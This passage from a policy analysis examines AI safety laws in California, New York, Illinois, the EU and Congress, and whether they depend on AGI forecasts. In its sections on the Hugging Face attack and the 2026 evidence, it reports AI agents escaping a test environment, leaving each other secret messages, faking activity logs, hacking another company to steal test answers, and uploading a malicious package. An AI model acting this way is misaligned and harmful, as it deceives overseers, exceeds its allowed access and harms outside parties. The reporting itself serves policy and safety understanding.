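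Outsiders can check the safety frameworks because companies have to publish them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

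The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the accusation was especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company chooses its own safety plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

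#### The attack on Hugging Face

The hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI was running an internal test of its agents' hacking skills in June and July 2026. During the test, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test.

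OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, not from the state. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

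Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the rules that might have applied.

| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Nearest event that a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |
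| EU AI Act | In force, but the European Commission could not yet impose fines | A serious incident, such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days for a first report |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in effect | Similar to California's | 72 hours |

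The attack caused none of the harms in SB 53's other categories. The deception category comes closer to applying, because the agents had faked their logs. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking, so the exemption may not have applied. In that case, the deception was reportable only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could reasonably argue that it did, because hundreds of agents cooperated to evade their developer. The state evidently disagreed, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

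This was more a gap in the law's coverage than a failure to enforce it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He has a good case, because SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But whether the attack met that condition would have been open to argument.

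The European rules were broader as written. The code of practice names cyberattacks, so OpenAI had fairly clearly committed to report under it. Its legal duty was less clear, because the Act covers models placed on the European market and a developer could dispute whether that includes a model still in internal testing. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack. It does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules since, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case. The EU has separately delayed other parts of the Act.

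#### California's lawsuit

Bonta acted even though the attack was not reportable under SB 53. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that his office opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. He sued on 16 November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blames the attack on the company's lack of safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

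California's general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices could support a claim like this. SB 53 could too in some circumstances, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the state wins under the general laws, AI companies will have a reason to be careful even where SB 53 is weak. But that win would be little evidence of whether officials can enforce SB 53's own duties.

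Bonta sued about four months after an attack that had a named victim and worldwide publicity, but the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no known action in ten months. The attack was also more serious, so the difference doesn't prove that publicity decides which cases he brings. It does fit Peters and Hogwood's finding that government activity tends to peak with public concern or soon after it. Enforcement will face a harder test when a company breaks a paperwork rule in a year with few headlines about AI.

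Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

### Dates that will test the authorities

Several duties begin over the next 13 months, before or just after the forecast date passes.

| Date | What begins | What would suggest neglect |
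|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | California's yearly reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers' complaints | No reports by the end of the year, or reports too vague to compare |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law, and disclosure statements in Illinois | New York's office has few staff, or does not collect developers' contributions |
| 1 January 2028 | Safety frameworks and independent audits in Illinois, and yearly reports from New York's office | Audits that find nothing wrong anywhere, or failings that the state ignores |

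Under SB 53, California's incident reports begin in January 2027, though the law does not require the first one to appear that month. That report may be hard to interpret because it will contain only anonymised totals. A total of zero for 2026 would be weak evidence that AI was safe, since developers might have failed to report incidents or had incidents, like the Hugging Face attack, that fell outside the law's definition. Mission Local notes that SB 53 also did not cover break-outs by Anthropic's and Meta's agents.

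A low total could also lead legislators to conclude that the risk was small and cut the office's funding, and with fewer staff it would discover even less. Opponents could cite the same total in 2028 alongside a missed AGI date. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. That aim is sensible, but it depends on the state receiving enough information about serious incidents.

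SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal rule need not require any report to California, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. Developers could then follow strict rules while the office received almost no reports.

### Can reports and fees keep an office working?

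A yearly report gives an office a task that does not depend on public interest. Its staff have to collect and explain the figures, and legislators and journalists get a chance to ask why a number has changed. This could revive a little attention every year. California appears to be gaining some expertise for the work, since Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

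Reports can also become a formality. By 1995, Congress required so many reports from federal agencies that it passed a law ending many of them. New York City's consumer agency reviewed companies' compliance but missed nearly everything the comptroller's auditors found. A report is most useful when someone outside the office can check it, as the comptroller did. Illinois's independent auditors could do this for safety frameworks, though the companies they audit will pay them.

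Fees, like the contributions New York will collect from large developers, protect an office from budget cuts. The US Food and Drug Administration is an encouraging precedent. Drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews since 1992, and the money let it hire more reviewers and decide faster. Fees now pay for most of its work on medicines for people.

But drug companies need the agency's approval before they can sell a drug, which gives them a strong reason to want it well staffed. AI developers in New York must file a disclosure statement but don't need the office to approve each model, so they gain much less from paying for a capable regulator. They may press for lower contributions, or for an office that processes forms without investigating. Fees also can't make an attorney general sue, but they can pay for staff to find and document violations, which would make it harder for the attorney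 general to say that nobody knew about them.

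## Are AI laws being rolled back for reasons other than AGI timelines?

Since January 2025, politicians have revoked, delayed and rewritten AI rules. They have cited the cost to business, conflicting state rules, unfinished technical standards and competition with China, and none appears to have given a missed AGI forecast as the official reason. The pressures they cited will probably still exist in 2028 whether or not AGI has arrived, so the repeal of an AI law that year would not by itself show that a failed forecast was the cause.

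### Washington's campaign against AI rules

The first AI policy to be rolled back was President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to remove other policies that acted as "barriers to American AI innovation". In July 2024, nine months before *AI 2027* came out, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, so disappointment with that forecast can't explain the decision.

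Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, after a five-year compromise failed, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. EWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. Many of them wanted to keep state laws that protected children, consumers and musicians.

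The Senate vote to remove the moratorium makes the opposition to it look more united than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Talk of imminent AGI had not prevented the House from trying to suspend nearly every state AI law. The House passed the moratorium a month after *AI 2027* appeared and about six months before the forecasters announced that they had moved their dates.

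Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, after a second attempt in Congress to block them failed. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump argued that 50 sets of rules made compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order does not mention AGI.

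Doubts about AGI are more likely to have contributed to this order than to any other rollback. Sacks, who helped shape it, had dismissed the idea of a rapid takeoff four months earlier, and someone who thinks superintelligence is far off has less reason to want safety laws. But he had already supported the moratorium in June, before GPT-5 disappointed people.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. New York enacted its revised RAISE Act three months after the order, and Illinois later passed SB 315.

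### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's legislature abandoned most of its AI Act before companies had to obey any of it. The Act, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it, and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The legislature did, however, postpone the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, so the original Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

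The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Companies also no longer have to carry out impact assessments or run risk-management programmes (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). But the state must now write detailed rules, which had been optional. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

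Businesses had complained for two years about the cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected companies to avoid Colorado because of the Act. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, came to share some of these doubts. He told CBS News that the Act had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The legislature voted for the first delay four months before Trump's December order singled out the law for criticism.

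AGI timelines were irrelevant to this dispute because the Act covered software that employers and lenders were already using.

The European Union's delay also concerned AI already in use. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, and most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and they will now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Commission's main reasons were that the technical standards companies needed were late and that compliance cost too much.

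In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. Six months later the Commission still proposed the delay. The delay did not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the ones that deal with loss of control and other catastrophic risks. If fear of AGI had been falling in Brussels, those rules would have been the obvious ones to postpone.

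The new start date for the EU's high-risk rules, December 2027, is also the last month in which a forecast of AGI by 2027 could come true. If the EU postpones the rules again, some commentators will probably connect the delay to the forecast, though late standards would be a much simpler explanation.

### What New York gave up

New York's case is more relevant to AGI because the RAISE Act deals with catastrophes. The legislature passed the first version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace it with a text modelled on California's SB 53, which they did in March 2026. The table compares the two versions.

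| Subject | First RAISE Act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | A developer may not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safeguards | A developer must have appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Test records | Detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
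| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing for training cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Incidents to report | Include stolen model weights, failed controls and unrequested behaviour by a model, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly those that have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

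The ban on deployment was the most important loss. Under the first version, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company had followed its own safety plan. Under the replacement, a company that writes a weak plan and follows it has mostly complied with the law. The ban would have been hard to apply, though, because the bill did not define "unreasonable" risk, and a judge with no technical training would have had to decide whether a model's benefits justified a small chance of disaster.

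The first version of New York's law would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, but the replacement takes effect in January 2027. Under the first version, the 72-hour reporting rule would have been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state could have argued that the attack met the original definition of a reportable incident, which the replacement changed, because the agents had acted in ways nobody requested and the company's controls had failed.

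Legislators also gained something in the exchange. The text that the New York State Legislature adopted in 2026 counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people, down from 100 in the first version. It requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use only internally. Unlike the first version, it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. An active office could use that power to recover part of what the legislature gave up.

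Hochul presented the new version as a common standard for the country's two leading technology states. AI companies and their trade groups had lobbied against the first version. That version contained no findings, so nobody had to discredit a forecast to weaken it. The legislature added findings only in the replacement.

### Federal bills that would override the states

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not laws on how people use the models. It would also have created federal duties much like those in SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California,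 New York and Illinois as "federalized".

The override would have lapsed after three years, so the state laws could have come back into force unless the states had repealed them. Critics still objected. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum while AI was changing quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

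The sponsors reworked the safety part and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Its override is narrower and applies only to state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the override's targets and mentions no three-year limit. The FRONTIER Act could therefore be a greater threat to these three laws than the earlier bill.

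In return, the federal government would gain powers that no state has. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Licensed outside bodies would continually assess the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also makes any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, whereas SB 53 does so only if someone has died or been injured. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under the federal Act.

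If Congress passed this bill, somewhat stronger federal versions could replace the main duties in California's SB 53. Someone counting repealed and overridden state laws would record this as a defeat for AI safety, even though companies would have to do more than before.

The handover could leave gaps, however. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, so if the override took effect at once, they could go up to a year with neither a state nor a federal duty to publish. Even some supporters wanted state laws to remain until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a website that republishes congressional press releases. The bill also lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to dangerous models that needed less computing power.

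The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued mainly from competition and from what AI was already doing. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte spoke of clear rules and American leadership, while Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week. None of the six members quoted there mentioned AGI or a year. The bill has no findings section, so its text would contain no forecast either.

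Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated with Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Companies could challenge these blocks in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

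The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and had published no text by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

House plans that emerged in November would set federal rules but leave stronger state laws in force. Illinois could keep requiring incident reports within 72 hours even if the federal deadline were 15 days. Companies would get less of the uniformity they want, and legislators who care mainly about uniformity would have less reason to vote for the plans.

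Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control. A federal law that only removes state rules is therefore unlikely before 2029. Congress could still override state rules in exchange for strong federal duties, since Democrats helped write both the House bills and the Senate plan, but Trump would have to sign the bill or two-thirds of each chamber would have to overturn his veto.

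### The competitiveness argument

Opponents of state AI laws argue that compliance costs money, that differing state rules multiply the cost, and that China gains whenever American companies slow down.

The argument that AI safety laws cost too much is strongest for small companies. Suppose a company spends a hypothetical $5 million a year to write a safety framework, hire auditors and report incidents. That would be about 1.5% of the yearly development budget of a company that spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, the minimum for a "large" developer in the FRONTIER Act. For a company that spent $10 billion, the minimum for the "very large" group, it would be 0.15%. Any other fixed cost would also take a share of the smaller company's budget ten times as large. California, New York and Illinois have responded to this objection by applying most of their requirements only to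 large developers.

Differences between state laws are a nuisance, but so far a modest one for frontier models. The three state laws share most of their definitions, and a company could usually comply with all of them by writing one framework and meeting the shortest deadline. New York's rewrite shows that states can make their laws match without help from Congress, although New York did so by giving up its strongest provisions. The objection to differing state laws is stronger for laws like Colorado's first AI Act, which would have applied to many ordinary employers and had no close equivalent elsewhere. It would also be stronger if another ten states passed frontier laws with conflicting definitions.

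The argument about China depends on how much a law delays development. American companies could plausibly lose their lead if they paused for a year, but SB 53 mostly requires documents, and a developer does not need California's permission to train or release a model. The RAISE Act also applies to any frontier model deployed in New York, so a large Chinese developer would have the same duties there, though not elsewhere. Some safety rules could even help the American side, if having to publish their precautions leads developers to protect their model weights better from foreign spies.

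### Does belief in near AGI help the case for deregulation?

People who expect AGI soon disagree about regulation, and so do people who doubt that it is near. The White House asked for advice on AI policy in February 2025, and companies replied in March. Anthropic, which expected powerful AI by early 2027, asked the government to test models for national security risks and tighten controls on chip exports. OpenAI also wrote as if AGI were close, but it asked the government to protect people's freedom to use AGI from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" and proposed relief from state rules. Among the doubters, Sacks wanted to override state laws, while Marcus had called for a federal AI agency.

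A simple model shows why a forecast alone doesn't settle the matter. Let *b* be a law's benefit against the harms AI can already do, *k* its ordinary cost, and *p* the chance that AGI is near. If AGI is near, the law also reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is worth *r*, but it may let a rival country get ahead, which costs *s*. The law's net value is

*b* − *k* + *p*(*r* − *s*)

The chance of near AGI, *p*, multiplies both the danger term *r* and the race term *s*. If *b* = 3 and *k* = 2, in arbitrary units, somebody who fears catastrophe more than defeat might set *r* = 8 and *s* = 5. That person values the law at 2.5 if *p* is 50% and at 1.3 if *p* is 10%. Another person, who agrees about *r* but sets *s* = 12, values the law at −1 if *p* is 50% and at 0.6 if it is 10%. For the second person, a longer timeline makes a harmful law worthwhile, because a short delay matters less in a longer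 race.

A missed AGI date could therefore weaken one argument for deregulation as well as one for safety laws, but the effect on deregulation would probably be small. Trump justified his orders on general grounds of economic strength and national security, and politicians can keep describing a race with China as long as both countries build AI.

### Which decisions depended on timelines?

The table gives the stated reason for each decision or proposal. The last two columns are estimates of what would have changed if the people responsible had expected AGI much later or much sooner. These estimates are judgements, because nobody can test them.

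| Case | Stated reason | If they had expected AGI later | If they had expected AGI sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked, January 2025 | Burden on innovation; political bias | No change | Probably no change |
| State-law moratorium rejected, July 2025 | States' power to protect children, artists and consumers | No change | Probably no change |
| EU high-risk rules delayed | Late standards; cost | No change | Probably no change |
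| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Conflicting rules; bias; race with adversaries | Perhaps less urgency | Unclear, since both the race and the danger would seem greater |
| First RAISE Act replaced, 2025–26 | A common standard with California | Probably no change | Perhaps a stronger law |
| Colorado's AI Act replaced, May 2026 | Cost to business | No change | No change |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | National standard; catastrophic risk | Perhaps no bill | Perhaps stronger duties |
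| Senate plan, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Perhaps no talks | Perhaps an agreement |

On these estimates, four of the eight cases would have ended the same way whatever people believed about AGI. Timelines could have affected the other four, but expecting AGI later would not always have made a law easier to roll back. If members of Congress had expected AGI much later, they might never have drafted the FRONTIER Act or the Senate plan, and SB 53 would then have faced fewer attempts to override it. But the escapes of AI agents in July might have prompted federal bills anyway.

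New York is where a shorter timeline would most plausibly have preserved a stronger law. In December 2025, a few weeks after the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, Hochul decided what to accept. If she and the legislative leaders had thought AGI was a year away, they might have insisted on keeping the ban on deploying dangerous models. But nothing in the official explanation suggests they discussed timelines, and California's legislature had left such a ban out of SB 53 before the forecasts changed.

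## Would a law justified by what AI can already do last longer?

A law justified by what AI can already do would probably be easier to defend after 2027 than one justified by a forecast of AGI, but it might not stay in force any longer. Its justification doesn't depend on AGI arriving by a certain date, and plenty of evidence for it emerged in 2026. However, descriptions of existing AI go out of date too. In December Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released in 2026 fell below the computing threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some precautions also work only if companies take them before the danger is visible, so legislators who want them have to rely on some kind of forecast.

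### The evidence from 2026

When California's legislators wrote findings about hacking and loss of control in 2025, they could say only that "there is concern", but a legislature writing findings today could describe actual events.

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. KQED reports that the agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that OpenAI traced the attack to several models, including one it had not yet released. SB 53 does not require a transparency report until a company deploys a model. The unreleased model's role in the attack would help a legislature justify rules for models that a company uses only internally. Hugging Face remarked that the industry had been forecasting this kind of attack, so lawmakers could now cite an actual case instead of a prediction.

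A legislature could also cite four break-ins by Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment, whereas OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. Both cases would support a rule requiring developers to isolate their tests, but only OpenAI's would support a rule about AI that deceives its developer.

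Criminals' use of AI is weaker evidence for these laws. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such hacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A legislator could reasonably conclude that companies need better passwords and quicker software updates, which a law about frontier developers' safety plans does not provide.

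California's officials already argue from incidents. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that had worked together to defeat security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he was responding to alarm over rogue AI and that his order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He had objected to the bill partly because it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The incidents seem to have helped change his position after warnings about future AI had failed to persuade him.

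The state published its recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

- baseline safety standards set by the state instead of by each company
- independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment
- power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
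- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and a new legislature will decide what to do with them.

### Why recent evidence may not be enough

As far as is known, the 2026 incidents did not kill anyone. A legislator who cites a break-in at a software company to justify a law about events that kill more than 50 people still has to predict that more capable AI will do worse. Any law meant to prevent harm needs a prediction of this kind. The advantage of justifying the law by what AI can already do is that the prediction has no date and starts from something that has happened.

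Companies may also fix the problem that a legislature cites. If developers isolate their tests properly in 2027 and no agent escapes over the next three years, they could say that the law addresses an old mistake. Supporters would reply that the law helped prevent further escapes, and the two sides would repeat the argument over Y2K.

Laws about AI already in use have fared poorly so far. Colorado abandoned most of its AI Act before it took effect, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and New York City barely enforced its law on hiring tools. All three placed duties on many ordinary businesses, so cost and weak enforcement may explain their fate better than how legislators justified them. Still, these cases show that addressing a present problem doesn't guarantee that a law will last.

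### When waiting for evidence is too late

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement shows why some laws need a forecast. If the state waited until an AI model had designed a stronger successor without human help, and that successor had designed another, officials might no longer understand what they were trying to control. The Governor of California justified the package partly by the recent break-ins, but they are better evidence for the shutdown power than for the cap. To justify the cap, legislators have to judge where AI research is going.

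Ziosi describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The reports SB 53 requires may supply evidence in the meantime, but they won't prevent a catastrophe that happens early.

Institutions also take years to build. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, the philosopher Toby Ord compares governments to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. A mayor who hears there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year would be irresponsible to plan only for the 80% chance that there won't be one. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He argues that this uncertainty is unlikely to end until transformative AI is upon us, when only blunt and hasty responses will be possible.

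According to Ord, Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term and a 35% chance of arriving during the next. On those figures, a government that waited until January 2029 and then took four years to build a capable agency would have a 63% chance of being too late. Ord's longer timeline implies a lower chance, but still one too high to ignore.

This argument relies on a forecast, but it would still hold if 2027 passed without AGI. Ord also warns that if many years pass without the changes advocates described, people may regard their ideas as discredited. He therefore recommends that advocates be less willing to make claims that would look foolish if AI arrives late.

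#### Which policies would people regret?

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) raised the same worry in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*. He wrote that if advocates dramatised particular misuses of AI to convince policymakers that they were imminent, and the misuses never happened, the advocates could seem like "Chicken Little", the children's story character who thinks the sky is falling. People would then take less notice of later risks. Because Clark was writing about predicted misuses, his warning applies to demonstrations of what AI can do today as well as to forecasts of AGI.

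Clark divided policies by whether people would regret them if powerful AI came late. Third-party evaluation of models, better monitoring of the economy and investment in developers' security would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2040. Mandatory testing before release would be costly if the danger were distant, and could provoke the kind of backlash that met SB 1047. But Clark thought the first group would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and he did not conclude that governments should limit themselves to those policies.

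Mandatory testing is easier to justify without forecasting imminent AGI than it was when Clark wrote in March 2025. Its supporters then had to appeal mainly to future dangers, but California's officials now recommend it after dozens of escapes and break-ins. A legislature that passed it in 2025 would have relied on a forecast, but would now have better evidence for its decision.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, counts an indefinite pause on frontier development among the policies that make sense on any timeline, because she believes the risk of catastrophe has been unacceptably high for at least two years. If she is right, a pause is justified whether AGI is due in 2027 or 2040. But a pause would sacrifice more every year, and someone who thought catastrophe unlikely before 2040 might accept safety reports now and still reject a pause. A pause therefore makes sense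 on any timeline only to people who share her view of the present risk.

#### Can urgency be worth the later embarrassment?

A forecast might help a law pass even if it later makes the law less likely to last. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing and, if it passes, an 82% chance of lasting ten years. Its chance of being in force a decade from now is about 25%. If sponsors add a warning of AGI by 2027, the chance of passage might rise to 40% while the chance of lasting ten years falls to 69%, the figure for a severe two-year backlash. The chance of the law being in force after a decade would then be about 28%. The warning would be worth including if it raised the chance of passage above about 36%.

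There is little evidence that a date has so large an effect. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, naming an earlier date for transformative AI did not increase support for any policy. Legislators may respond differently from the public, and forecasts have made some officials take AGI seriously. But incidents can create urgency too, as happened in California in September 2026, and they don't give opponents a date to quote.

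### A threshold that aged quickly

SB 53 bases its definition of a frontier model on present-day AI, and that definition has already begun to fail. Its 10^26 threshold dates from Biden's executive order of October 2023, so it was almost two years old when California adopted it. Anthropic (2025) supported the bill and called the threshold "an acceptable starting point", but warned that it might not cover some powerful models.

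In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. These models therefore fall below SB 53's threshold even though the law counts later training.

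SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic itself. The law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model, and another participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that Anthropic's largest models exceed the threshold. But most of the duties in AGORA's copy of the law apply only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold or apply its safety framework to it. If such a model caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage but not require the company to report it. A developer that had never trained a model above the threshold would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

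Anthropic says it publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, so readers may not notice a difference for now. They would notice one if the company cut back its reports, or if a less careful competitor reached the same abilities with less computation.

Greater efficiency, which LawAI expected to make the threshold outdated, explains much of the change. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 with about an eighth of the computation. The threshold would have to fall tenfold roughly every 15 months to keep covering the same abilities, because

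log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

SB 53 is meant to cover the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of ability, so its threshold doesn't need to fall as fast. But it must still fall if models that advance the frontier are already below it.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would cover some of the models that the current threshold misses. That might not be enough for long, since Anthropic said many of its models had used considerably less than 10^26. A lower threshold would also cover more small developers, although SB 53's heaviest duties would still apply only to large ones.

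#### Who can change the number?

California anticipated this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives no end date for these reviews. A yearly review is safer than a sunset clause because the law stays in force if nobody acts on the review, though so does any outdated definition.

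The department can only advise. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general change key definitions by regulation, while the final law leaves any change to the legislature. A California State Assembly analysis records the same amendment and another that excluded models below the computing threshold. Together, these amendments made the law depend more on that threshold and made the threshold harder to change.

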